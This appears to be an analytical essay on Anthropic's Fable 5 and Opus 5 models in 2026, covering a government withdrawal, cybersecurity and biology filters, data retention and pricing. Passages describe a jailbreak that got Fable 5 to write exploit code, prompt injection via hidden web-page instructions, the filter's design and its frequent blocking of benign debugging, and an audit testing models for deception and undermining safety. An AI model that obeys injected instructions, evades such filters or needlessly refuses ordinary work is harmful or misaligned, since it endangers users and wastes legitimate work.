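Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the Commerce Department had used its export control powers, which let the government restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described it as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

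According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no specifics about the security concern. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) lists the reasons given in press reports: worries about unauthorised Chinese access, fears about cyberattacks, and a warning from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. The administration said it feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models by prompting them in unusual ways to get past their safeguards.

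Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was minor. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, Opus 4.8 and two other companies' models found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could write the exploit demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, the cheapest it sells. Anthropic had an interest in that result, though it says it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government.

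The government eased the controls in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. A day later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency still had to approve Fable 5. The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Customers had been without the model for 18 full days, which Bove (2026) rounds down to two weeks in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

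In return, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, quick warning of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. It also trained a new safety classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, which was the only one of these terms that changed the product for Fable 5's customers.

During the withdrawal, developers found automated jobs frozen partway through, and companies rushed to substitute other models, including cheap Chinese ones, Axios reported. Hammond attributed a June dip in Anthropic's revenue growth largely to the order, but reported that growth had since recovered.

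There is less evidence that the withdrawal did lasting harm. Fable 5's daily volume on Vercel's gateway returned to its earlier level in July, and analysts and investors told Hammond that concern about further government limits had receded. Still, companies choosing a model in July for a product they meant to run for years had just seen Fable 5 withdrawn in one evening. Some may have chosen an Opus model for that reason, and a count of Fable 5's returning users would not include them.

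### What happens when a filter objects

Both models use a two-stage cybersecurity filter, which Anthropic describes in the Opus 5 system card. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. If the probe flags an exchange, a second AI model reviews it, and the filter blocks it or lets it through based on both results.

Anthropic's own apps send a blocked cybersecurity request to Opus 4.8 and notify the user. Developers using the API have to turn this fallback on, or the request is refused. Anthropic first offered them an automatic version, in beta, when it launched Opus 5. When a request is blocked by mistake, a chat user therefore gets a somewhat weaker answer, but a company's automated job could stop.

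Many security tasks are dual-use, meaning that they help both defenders and attackers. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four groups:

- **Prohibited**, such as writing ransomware. The filter should block all of these.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as testing a company's defences by breaking in. The filter should block these too, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it trusts.
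- **Low-risk dual use**, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find. The filter should let many through but still blocks a large fraction.
- **Benign**, such as debugging, secure coding and reading system logs. The filter should allow these, and any block is probably a mistake.

Anthropic sets the filter to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic calls this extra blocking a safety margin, and made Fable 5's much larger than any earlier model's.

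Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM, told SC Media that Fable 5 refused "even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post." Another researcher, Matt Suiche, said that asking for secure code set off the filter. Both comments date from the launch, before the July classifier made the filter stricter.

Anthropic's statement that at least 95% of sessions involve no fallback also dates from the launch. Fortune (2026) reported it along with Anthropic's admission that the filters would block some benign requests. The figure is an average across all users, including people who asked for recipes or help with a letter, so it is a poor measure of a software team's experience. On Frontier-Bench's technical tasks, the filters affected about a quarter of Fable 5's attempts.

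The biology filter was less selective. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it blocked almost all biology questions when Fable 5 launched. On 7 August, Anthropic replaced it with a filter that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Ordinary health questions then mostly got through, but requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. Anthropic said Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development, so drug companies had little reason to choose it for their research, whatever the price.

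### The cost to debugging

Anthropic warned that the July classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Mercor, a company that tests AI models on professional work, measured the effect by running Fable 5 before and after the withdrawal. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the model's score on APEX-SWE, a software engineering test, fell by roughly 10 points to 54.8%.

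| Mercor test | June | July | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE: integration | 61.3% | 59.3% | −2.0 |
| APEX-SWE: debugging a running system | 69.7% | 50.3% | −19.3 |
| APEX-Agents: professional services work | 43.6% | 43.3% | −0.3 |

The July score of 54.8% is the simple average of the two APEX-SWE parts. The same average for June is 65.5%, so the score fell by about 10.7 points. Debugging accounted for nine tenths of that drop, and scores on office work barely changed.

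It makes sense that debugging suffered most. The technique in Amazon's report, as Anthropic understood it, consisted mainly of asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. Programmers routinely make similar requests, so a classifier trained to recognise the technique would have trouble distinguishing it from ordinary debugging, which Anthropic lists among the uses the filter should allow.

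Mercor did not publish the number of tasks that fell back to Opus 4.8, but the scores give a rough idea. Opus 4.8 scored 45.3% on APEX-SWE overall. If it does equally well on the debugging part, it must have handled about 79% of those tasks to pull Fable 5's score down that far:

(69.7 − 50.3) / (69.7 − 45.3) ≈ 79%

If Opus 4.8 would score only 30% on debugging, the share falls to about half. It could be even lower if switching models mid-task also hurts performance. Any of these shares would be a serious problem for a team that bought Fable 5 to find faults in its live systems.

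Fable 5 still ranked first on APEX-SWE after its return, but its lead over Opus 4.8 shrank from about 20 points to 9.5. Its price per token remained twice that of Opus 4.8. Companies that tested the two models side by side in July would have found a smaller benefit for the same extra money.

*Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described users' complaints within days of the return that the model had got worse, with coding tasks more restricted and basic biology questions blocked. Mercor's results support the complaint about coding, but they also suggest that many businesses would not have noticed, because the loss was confined to one kind of work. Ramp's model-level sample leans towards technology firms, so the filter probably did more harm in that sample than among businesses generally.

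### Why Opus 5 could have lighter filters

Based on its own tests, Anthropic expected Opus 5's cybersecurity filters to trigger about 85% less often than Fable 5's. At that rate, a team with typical work that triggered the filters 20 times a week on Fable 5 would trigger them about three times a week on Opus 5.

Anthropic's two descriptions of the Opus 5 filters seem to conflict. The launch announcement describes them as similar to Opus 4.8's, with stronger protection in a few areas. The system card says they match Fable 5's, except that users may look for flaws in source code, the readable form that programmers write. Opus 5 still blocks searching for flaws in compiled programs, the machine-readable form that customers receive, because attackers are more likely to have only the compiled version.

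Anthropic found that Opus 5's filters caught nearly as many harmful requests as Fable 5's while blocking far fewer defensive coding tasks. If Opus 5's filters also intervened 85% less often, most of what Fable 5's filters stopped was probably ordinary programming or defensive work.

Anthropic justified the change by pointing to what Opus 5 can do with a flaw once it has found one. It deliberately did not train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks. The model improved at them anyway as it became more capable in general, but much more at finding flaws than at exploiting them. These are results with the filters off:

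| Result | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147: attempts that produced a working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |

Anyone who got past Fable 5's filters would have Mythos 5's abilities and so be a stronger attacker. That is a reason to give Fable 5 a larger safety margin.

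The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 varies by task. On ExploitBench, which covers flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Opus 5 produced 99 complete exploits and Mythos 5 produced 132. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested early versions of Opus 5 on simulated attacks against company networks and judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 at breaking through small networks with weak security. Opus 5 completed one such attack in eight of ten attempts. Anthropic's case for lighter filters is therefore good for writing exploits but weaker for attacks that combine known techniques, though the filters still block both.

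Mowshowitz asked why Anthropic couldn't apply the improved filter to Fable 5 too, given that it seemed about as hard to bypass. Part of the reason may be political, since Fable 5's stricter classifier was part of the settlement that ended the export controls, and Anthropic would have been loosening it less than four weeks later.

For security work on source code, Opus 5 was probably the better product as well as the cheaper one. Anthropic reported in Fable 5's system card that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, because Opus 4.8 ends up answering them. Opus 5 is allowed to do much of this work itself, and it found flaws in twice as many targets as Opus 4.8. From launch day, businesses already in Anthropic's verification programme for security professionals could also get a less restricted version of Opus 5.

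### The alignment audit

Anthropic also called Opus 5 its best-aligned model to date, meaning the one that behaves most closely to how the company intends. The claim is based on an automated audit that Anthropic designed and ran. Two AI models, a version of Opus 4.8 and a Mythos model, tested Opus 5 in about 3,200 sessions, and Mythos 5 scored how Opus 5 behaved. The sessions drew on about 1,600 scenarios, including requests for help with fraud or weapons, chances to deceive the user or undermine safety measures, and routine work.

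Opus 5 scored better overall than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. It co-operated least with misuse and took fewer reckless actions. The launch announcement also includes Fable 5 among the models that Opus 5 beat. The system card's comparison doesn't name Fable 5, but this is consistent with the announcement because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model.

The audit is useful for comparing Anthropic's models with each other, but it is weak evidence of how they will behave for customers because Anthropic graded its own product with its own model. Opus 5 also did slightly worse than Mythos 5 at obeying explicit restrictions. In a separate review of Opus 5's training, Anthropic found a surprising number of cases where the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. Later that summer, after incidents in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by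 misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

A related risk matters more to businesses that let AI agents browse the web, because attackers can hide instructions in a page that the agent may obey. With Anthropic's extra protections off, these attacks succeeded in 3.7% of attempts against Opus 5 and 29.7% against Mythos 5. None succeeded against either model with the strongest protections on, so Opus 5's advantage would disappear for customers who use them.

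Neither result is likely to have affected spending much. The people who explained Fable 5's weak sales to Hammond cited price, performance, politics and data rules.

### Who imposed the data retention rule

Business customers who use Fable 5 must let Anthropic, or the cloud company that supplies the model, store their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. Opus 5 has no such requirement.

Paraphrasing Kharazian, Hammond wrote that the Trump administration had imposed the data retention rule. This appears to be a mistake, though it may not be Kharazian's. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the policy took effect on 9 June, the day Fable 5 launched and three days before the government's order. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic described the rule as its own, called it "a policy change that carries real costs for us with customers", and defended it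 as a way to study and stop jailbreaks. The commitments Anthropic published when Fable 5 returned do not mention retention.

Anthropic's reason for the rule is that some misuse is visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question, hoping one gets through. Each version may look harmless, and a filter that keeps no record of earlier requests will miss the pattern.

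The rule changed nothing for most customers, because Anthropic already stored conversations from its individual plans and from the chat app in Claude Enterprise. It affected organisations with zero data retention, an arrangement under which Anthropic keeps no copy of their prompts or answers. These organisations typically have it because of privacy law or promises to their own clients, and many would need a lawyer's approval to give it up.

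Anthropic says its staff cannot read stored conversations by default. It also says it logs every access and deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires otherwise. Customers who buy directly from Anthropic can turn storage on for one workspace and leave it off in the others. A bank could therefore use Fable 5 on its public website's code without exposing its customers' records, but it would have to set up separate workspaces and make sure employees used the right one.

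GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant, offered Fable 5 to business customers with the model switched off (GitHub, 2026). An administrator had to turn it on and, by doing so, acknowledge the storage rule. Until then, the company's developers would not have been able to select Fable 5. The other Claude models in Copilot kept zero data retention.

The June withdrawal added to the trouble caused by the data rules. Some companies using Amazon's Bedrock service had changed their account settings to allow data sharing during the three days the model was on sale. After the withdrawal, InfoQ (2026) advised them to change the settings back. To use the model when it returned in July, they would have had to allow data sharing again.

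The best evidence that the retention rule lost Anthropic sales is that the company later relaxed it. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported on 2 September that businesses had complained that the rule made it hard to use the models with sensitive information. The headline overstates the change, because 30-day storage was still the default in November, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Eligible customers could get a temporary exemption while Anthropic built a system to let them hold the stored data themselves. Anthropic probably would not have done this for a few small accounts. The exemption came too late to affect the August figures.

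### Rationing on subscriptions

Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in several paid subscriptions at no extra cost until 22 June, but the withdrawal ended the offer after three days. When the model came back, subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it until 7 July. After complaints, Anthropic extended their access to 12 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Subscribers had about 15 days of included use in the model's first five weeks. Under the terms Anthropic announced when the model returned, they would have to buy credits once the included access ended.

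Opus 5 arrived 12 days after the extension ended. It became the default on Claude Max and the strongest model on Claude Pro, the cheaper individual plan. Subscribers could use Opus 5, which was nearly equal to Fable 5, as part of their plan, or pay extra each time they used Fable 5.

Little of this appears in Ramp's model-level data, but it could have affected business spending indirectly, since developers who get used to a model on their own subscription may ask for it at work. Developers had very little time to get used to Fable 5 that way.

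### How much the restrictions mattered

The analysts and investors in Hammond's article ranked price and performance above political uncertainty, meaning the risk that the government might restrict Fable 5 again. Their view and Kharazian's point about retention rules can both hold, because a company could have stopped worrying about new restrictions by August and still have been unable to accept the retention rule. Kharazian also said only that the rule had hampered Fable 5, so price may still have mattered more.

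Ramp's July figures give an idea of how large the effect of retention would have to be. Fable 5 had 11.4% of the sample's spending on Anthropic's models, while GPT-5.6 Sol had 23% of the spending on OpenAI's. Suppose that companies unable to accept the storage rule accounted for a fraction z of the Anthropic spending, and that they bought no Fable 5 at all. Its share among the remaining companies would be:

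11.4% / (1 − z)

If z was a quarter, Fable 5's share among companies free to buy it was about 15%. That share would match Sol's only if z was about half. A value that high seems unlikely but is possible, because a few very large customers account for most of the spending and large companies are the most likely to have zero data retention. More likely, retention explains part of the gap between the two flagships and price explains much of the rest.

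A much smaller shift in work would have been enough to put Opus 5 ahead of Fable 5. Work that moved to Opus 5 because of a restriction would have cost about twice as much on Fable 5, if token use was the same. In Vantage's data for early August, Opus 5 had 31.6% of spending and Fable 5 had 28.4%. The two would have been level if the work behind about 3% of Opus 5's spending had been done on Fable 5 instead, at double the cost. In Ramp's sample, the figure is about 14%, using the estimated daily rates for late July.

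Together, the filters and the storage rule could easily have moved 3% of Opus 5's business. It is harder to believe they moved 14%, because most of that business seems to have come from Opus 4.8 customers, who could have paid double for Fable 5 in early July and mostly didn't. Some of them were surely companies with zero data retention, or software teams whose debugging requests kept going to Opus 4.8 anyway. For them, Opus 5 was the first model close to Fable 5's level without those problems.

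## What followed for prices, revenue and later models

AI companies spend heavily to train each new flagship model, and they try to earn the money back by charging a premium while it is the best model available. If few businesses buy the flagship, the company may not recover what it spent. For Anthropic, the effect depended on whether those businesses bought another Anthropic model instead.

### The argument from Fable 5's sales

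In Ramp's August letter, Kharazian argued that because OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Anthropic were gaining business customers more slowly, more of their growth had to come from companies that already spent a lot on AI. Those companies were putting more of their money into open-source models. The labs could respond by selling better, more expensive models, and Fable 5 tested whether those companies would buy one. After a month, it accounted for 11.4% of spending on Anthropic's models.

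Kharazian concluded that Fable 5 marked "a new upper bound for how much businesses are willing to spend". To exceed that bound, a lab would need a model clearly better than Fable 5 and would have to stay well ahead of its competitors. Kharazian thought this increasingly unlikely, with open-source models only a few months behind.

Clements, the Accel partner whose firm has invested in Anthropic, said most people don't need to work at the frontier, whereas Kharazian's explanation is mostly about price. If price is the obstacle, a cheaper Fable should sell well, but if most work doesn't need a model that good, cutting the price wouldn't help much. Opus 5's quick success gives some support to the price explanation, because businesses adopted a model close to Fable 5's level once one was available at half the price. But most of them were probably upgrading from Opus 4.8 at the same price per token,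 and people will accept a better model at no extra cost whether they need it or not.

I put less weight on the "upper bound" than Kharazian did. It comes from one month of data on a model with strict filters and a data storage rule, so some companies that could afford the model may have avoided it for those reasons. The close competitor also turned out to be another Anthropic model.

Kharazian later changed part of the argument. Ramp's September letter says open-source and Chinese models did not cause the fall in spending and prices, since only about 3.6% of businesses used the platforms that supply them. By then Kharazian was more worried about price cuts and about cheaper models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

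### Three replies

Anthropic gets paid whichever of its models a customer uses, but the financial effect of a switch to Opus 5 depends on what the customer would have done otherwise. Suppose a company pays $100 for work on Fable 5, which costs Anthropic an invented $40 in computing, and then moves that work to Opus 5 at half the price and half the computing cost. The amount left for training and other fixed costs falls from $60 to $30. If the company would otherwise have moved to OpenAI, Anthropic has kept $30 it would have lost. If the work came from Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5, Anthropic has lost nothing.

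A second reply is based on revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue, its current rate of sales projected over a year, rose 38% in two or three months, from $47 billion in May to $65 billion at the end of July, according to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026). This shows that Anthropic could grow very fast while its flagship had a small share of sales. But Opus 5 went on sale only on 24 July, so the rise is almost no evidence of what happens when a cheaper model overtakes the flagship. The revenue figures for August and September are a better test, and they are much less impressive.

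The third reply is that a flagship can pay for itself without selling well. A lab can use a large model's answers to train a smaller one, or reuse the methods it developed for the large model. If Anthropic did either with Opus 5, some of Opus 5's revenue is a return on Fable 5. A lab can also use its best model to help build the next one. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share-sale filing, Mowshowitz (2026) describes this as Anthropic's core business plan. That plan is a good reason to keep training flagships, but it may not produce high profits, because rivals can do the same and compete on price.

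The original argument also overstates how much Anthropic relied on flagship sales to fund its training. Mowshowitz reports that the company had raised $141 billion from investors, still had $131 billion on hand, and had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year.

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at $895.4 billion, or about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate of sales. Anthropic therefore needs its revenue to grow a great deal, but that growth could come from Opus, Sonnet or Haiku as well as from Fable.

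New models seem essential to that growth. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, found that models no more than six months old brought in over 80% of current revenue. Customers weren't staying with older models, even if those models could handle most business work, as analysts and investors told Hammond. The figure includes both new Opus and new Fable models, so it supports continued spending on training but doesn't show that the largest models are the ones worth training.

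### What Ramp found from September to November

As of Ramp's September letter, the average price of a token had fallen 41% since March. Frontier models' share of tokens had fallen from 53% to 45% since August, though it was still higher than at the start of July. This fall in share is more worrying for the labs than Opus 5 overtaking Fable 5, because work that moves to models such as Sonnet and OpenAI's Terra is lost to both Fable and Opus.

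A shift to cheaper classes of model explains only a small part of the fall in prices, however. Kharazian's later figures give frontier models 67.7% of spending in September. With about 45% of the tokens, their average price was roughly 2.6 times that of other models:

(67.7 / 45) ÷ (32.3 / 55) ≈ 2.6

At that ratio, a drop in the frontier share from 53% to 45% would lower the average price by about 7%. Since the start of August, Anthropic's effective price had fallen 22% and OpenAI's 38%. Most of the decline must have come from list-price cuts, discounts, more reuse of stored text, or moves between models within the same class.

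Businesses leaving Fable 5 for Opus 5 can't explain much of the 22% drop in Anthropic's average price either. Fable 5 accounted for 6% of Anthropic's tokens in July, at an effective price of roughly $2.20 per million. If all of those tokens had moved to Opus 5 at half the price, Anthropic's average would have dropped by less than 7 cents per million, compared with the actual drop of about 25 cents.

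Ramp reported in its October letter, the third in the "Cracks" series, that spending on tokens had hardly grown in August or September. Spending set a record in early October, but it was only 1.5% above the August peak, according to Xu Chao (许超) in Wallstreetcn's *AI交易裂缝扩大* (2026). Xu also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that total demand for tokens had grown about 18-fold since December, while demand for high-margin frontier models had grown half as fast.

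Kharazian's November letter was slightly more encouraging for the labs. AI spending rose 1.65% in October to a new peak, and frontier models' share of spending rose from 67.7% to 69.5%. The average price per token fell 21% over the latest month. If the two changes cover the same period and customers, businesses used about 29% more tokens for 1.65% more money:

1.0165 / 0.79 ≈ 1.29

Lower prices came with enough extra use to keep total spending roughly level. Labs that have promised hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power need spending to grow, but in October it grew by only 0.5% for Anthropic's tokens and 2.1% for OpenAI's.

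Engineering teams still accounted for 72% of the spending Ramp could assign to a department, though their spending was below its summer high. The share from customer service and support had risen from 0.8% in June to 13.3%. Kharazian expects this kind of work to go to fast, cheap models. An earlier letter, *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* (Kharazian, 2026), identified image and video generation as a possible source of higher spending because it is expensive compared with text and code, though most businesses using it so far did so for marketing.

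Ramp has made large revisions to its figures for the heaviest users, so they call for some caution. The table shows median monthly AI spending per employee at the top 1% of firms, as reported in each letter. The two figures marked "about" are calculated from percentage changes.

| Ramp letter | July | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | $7,400 | | | |
| September | $7,976 | $7,205 | | |
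| October | $9,873 | about $8,570 | $9,568 | |
| November | | | about $9,400 | $10,200 |

The estimate for July rose by a third in two months. In the September letter, August's drop looked like evidence that the best customers were cutting back. Later data put the drop at 13% instead of 9.7%, but also showed that spending recovered in September and passed July's level in October. Kharazian had warned that holidays might explain some of the August drop, and the recovery fits that.

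These few firms matter most to the argument about flagships because they supply about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses, by Ramp's estimate, and are the most likely to have work that justifies Fable's price. Xu cites a lower estimate from the data company YipitData, which found that Anthropic's top 1% of customers supplied 46% of its revenue in August, up from 25% a year earlier. The estimates may differ partly because Ramp's covers businesses and YipitData's covers Anthropic's customers. By either estimate, a few companies could change Fable's sales by themselves.

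It is not clear how much of their work is the long, autonomous kind on which Fable models probably have an advantage. SaaStr describes these companies as running agents around the clock, but across businesses as a whole, most AI use seems to start with employees at work. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens with Kharazian, 2026) found in Ramp's data that Sunday's share of weekly token use had fallen from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as its share of card purchases. This gives some support to Clements's view, but the test would miss an agent that someone starts on Monday morning and leaves running for eight hours.

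### Price cuts and Anthropic's revenue

OpenAI cut prices first and further. Its largest cuts, of up to 80% on its Luna and Terra models, came in late July, according to Xu. In August it cut Sol's list price by 20%, to $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, as Nusca reported. That made Sol cheaper than Opus 5, which had been the same price, and left Fable 5's list price at two and a half times Sol's, up from twice.

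Rike and Buchanan (2026) report in *AI to ROI News & Analysis* that Anthropic announced its own price cuts in August and released Haiku 5.5 in October with a 90% price cut to match Luna. If the 90% cut is from Haiku 4.5's price, the new price would be about 10 cents for input and 50 cents for output.

Kharazian told Roytburg that Anthropic "probably has some pricing power", since it had charged nearly twice as much as OpenAI all year, but that this advantage was shrinking. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said at a conference in September that she would like business customers to pay for completed work instead of tokens. A lab paid this way could use whichever model did the job most cheaply, flagship or not, and would keep the savings when a better model needed fewer attempts.

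Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, is dated 26 October. An amended version a week later added results for the third quarter, the first to include Opus 5. Revenue was $4.72 billion in the first quarter, $11.56 billion in the second and $16.96 billion in the third. The third-quarter increase of $5.40 billion was smaller than the second-quarter increase of $6.84 billion.

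Most of the slowdown came after July. SaaStr calculates that revenue grew by 3 to 4% a month in August and September. If July's revenue was $5.4 billion, the quarterly total implies slightly faster growth, about 4.5% a month. From May to July, the monthly rate was 11 to 18%, depending on which part of May the $47 billion refers to.

Price cuts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, according to ZeroHedge's reading of the filing, which SaaStr cites. Because the number comes second-hand, it is best treated as approximate. To match the second quarter's increase, Anthropic would have needed another $1.44 billion, so price cuts of this size would explain about 42% of the shortfall:

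0.60 / 1.44 ≈ 42%

Even that may be too high, since lower prices probably brought in some extra use. SaaStr argues that price cuts mattered more than summer holidays, because a holiday dip would have to be about two and a half times the size of the one at Christmas to explain the whole gap. I think this is right, but price cuts and holidays together could still leave a good part of the gap unexplained, and the second quarter may just have been exceptional.

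Anthropic also went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported the loss along with the slower growth. Another $600 million in revenue, at no extra cost, would have brought the company roughly to break-even. Rijo ties the loss to $5 billion of short-term computing purchases. Cheaper models contributed to the slowdown, but the loss came more from the cost of running and training models.

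None of this isolates the effect of Opus 5 overtaking Fable 5. Customers who moved from Fable 5 to Opus 5 lowered Anthropic's revenue, while those who moved from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 may have raised it by using more tokens per task. Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter, though Ramp's October figure of 0.5% isn't an encouraging start.

Anthropic went ahead with its share sale despite slower growth. It went public on 19 November, selling about $81 billion of shares in the largest initial public offering on record, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

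### Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2

The two models in the August comparison were soon out of date. Fable 5.1 was on sale by early September, about 12 weeks after Fable 5's launch. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 followed in the autumn.

Anthropic says Opus 5.5 matches Fable 5.1 on most work and costs 40% less to run than Opus 5. SaaStr describes the 40% as a saving in cost per task, which can come from using fewer tokens as well as from lower list prices. Either way, a customer with a fixed amount of work pays less, and Anthropic needs customers to run about 1.7 times as many tasks to earn the same revenue.

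This was the second time in a few months that Anthropic had sold an Opus model close to the level of a recent Fable. Opus 5 had arrived 45 days after Fable 5. If the pattern continues, Anthropic will have only a short time to charge a premium for using each Fable model on ordinary work. It could extend that time by holding back the next Opus, but customers who found Fable too expensive might then choose OpenAI, which would probably be worse for Anthropic than losing some Fable sales to its own cheaper model.

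On the newer CursorBench, which has longer tasks, Fable 5.2 had a larger lead over Opus 5.5 than Fable 5 had over Opus 5. But at max effort it cost about four times as much per task as Opus 5.5, while Fable 5 had cost about twice as much as Opus 5. Fable 5.2 therefore looks more like a specialist product than Fable 5 did.

The wider gap in cost also makes it harder for Opus to stay ahead in spending, and Fable could regain the lead without gaining any users. At those costs, businesses would have to give Opus 5.5 about four tasks for every one they gave Fable 5.2 to spend the same on both.

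No public figure seems to show whether it has. Ramp's September and November letters combine Opus and Fable, and October's rise in the frontier share of spending could have come from either, or from OpenAI's models. Vantage's figures for the first half of August are the latest to separate the two. Vercel's autumn ranking doesn't settle the question either, because it counts teams, so a model with a few very large customers could miss the list and still take in more money.
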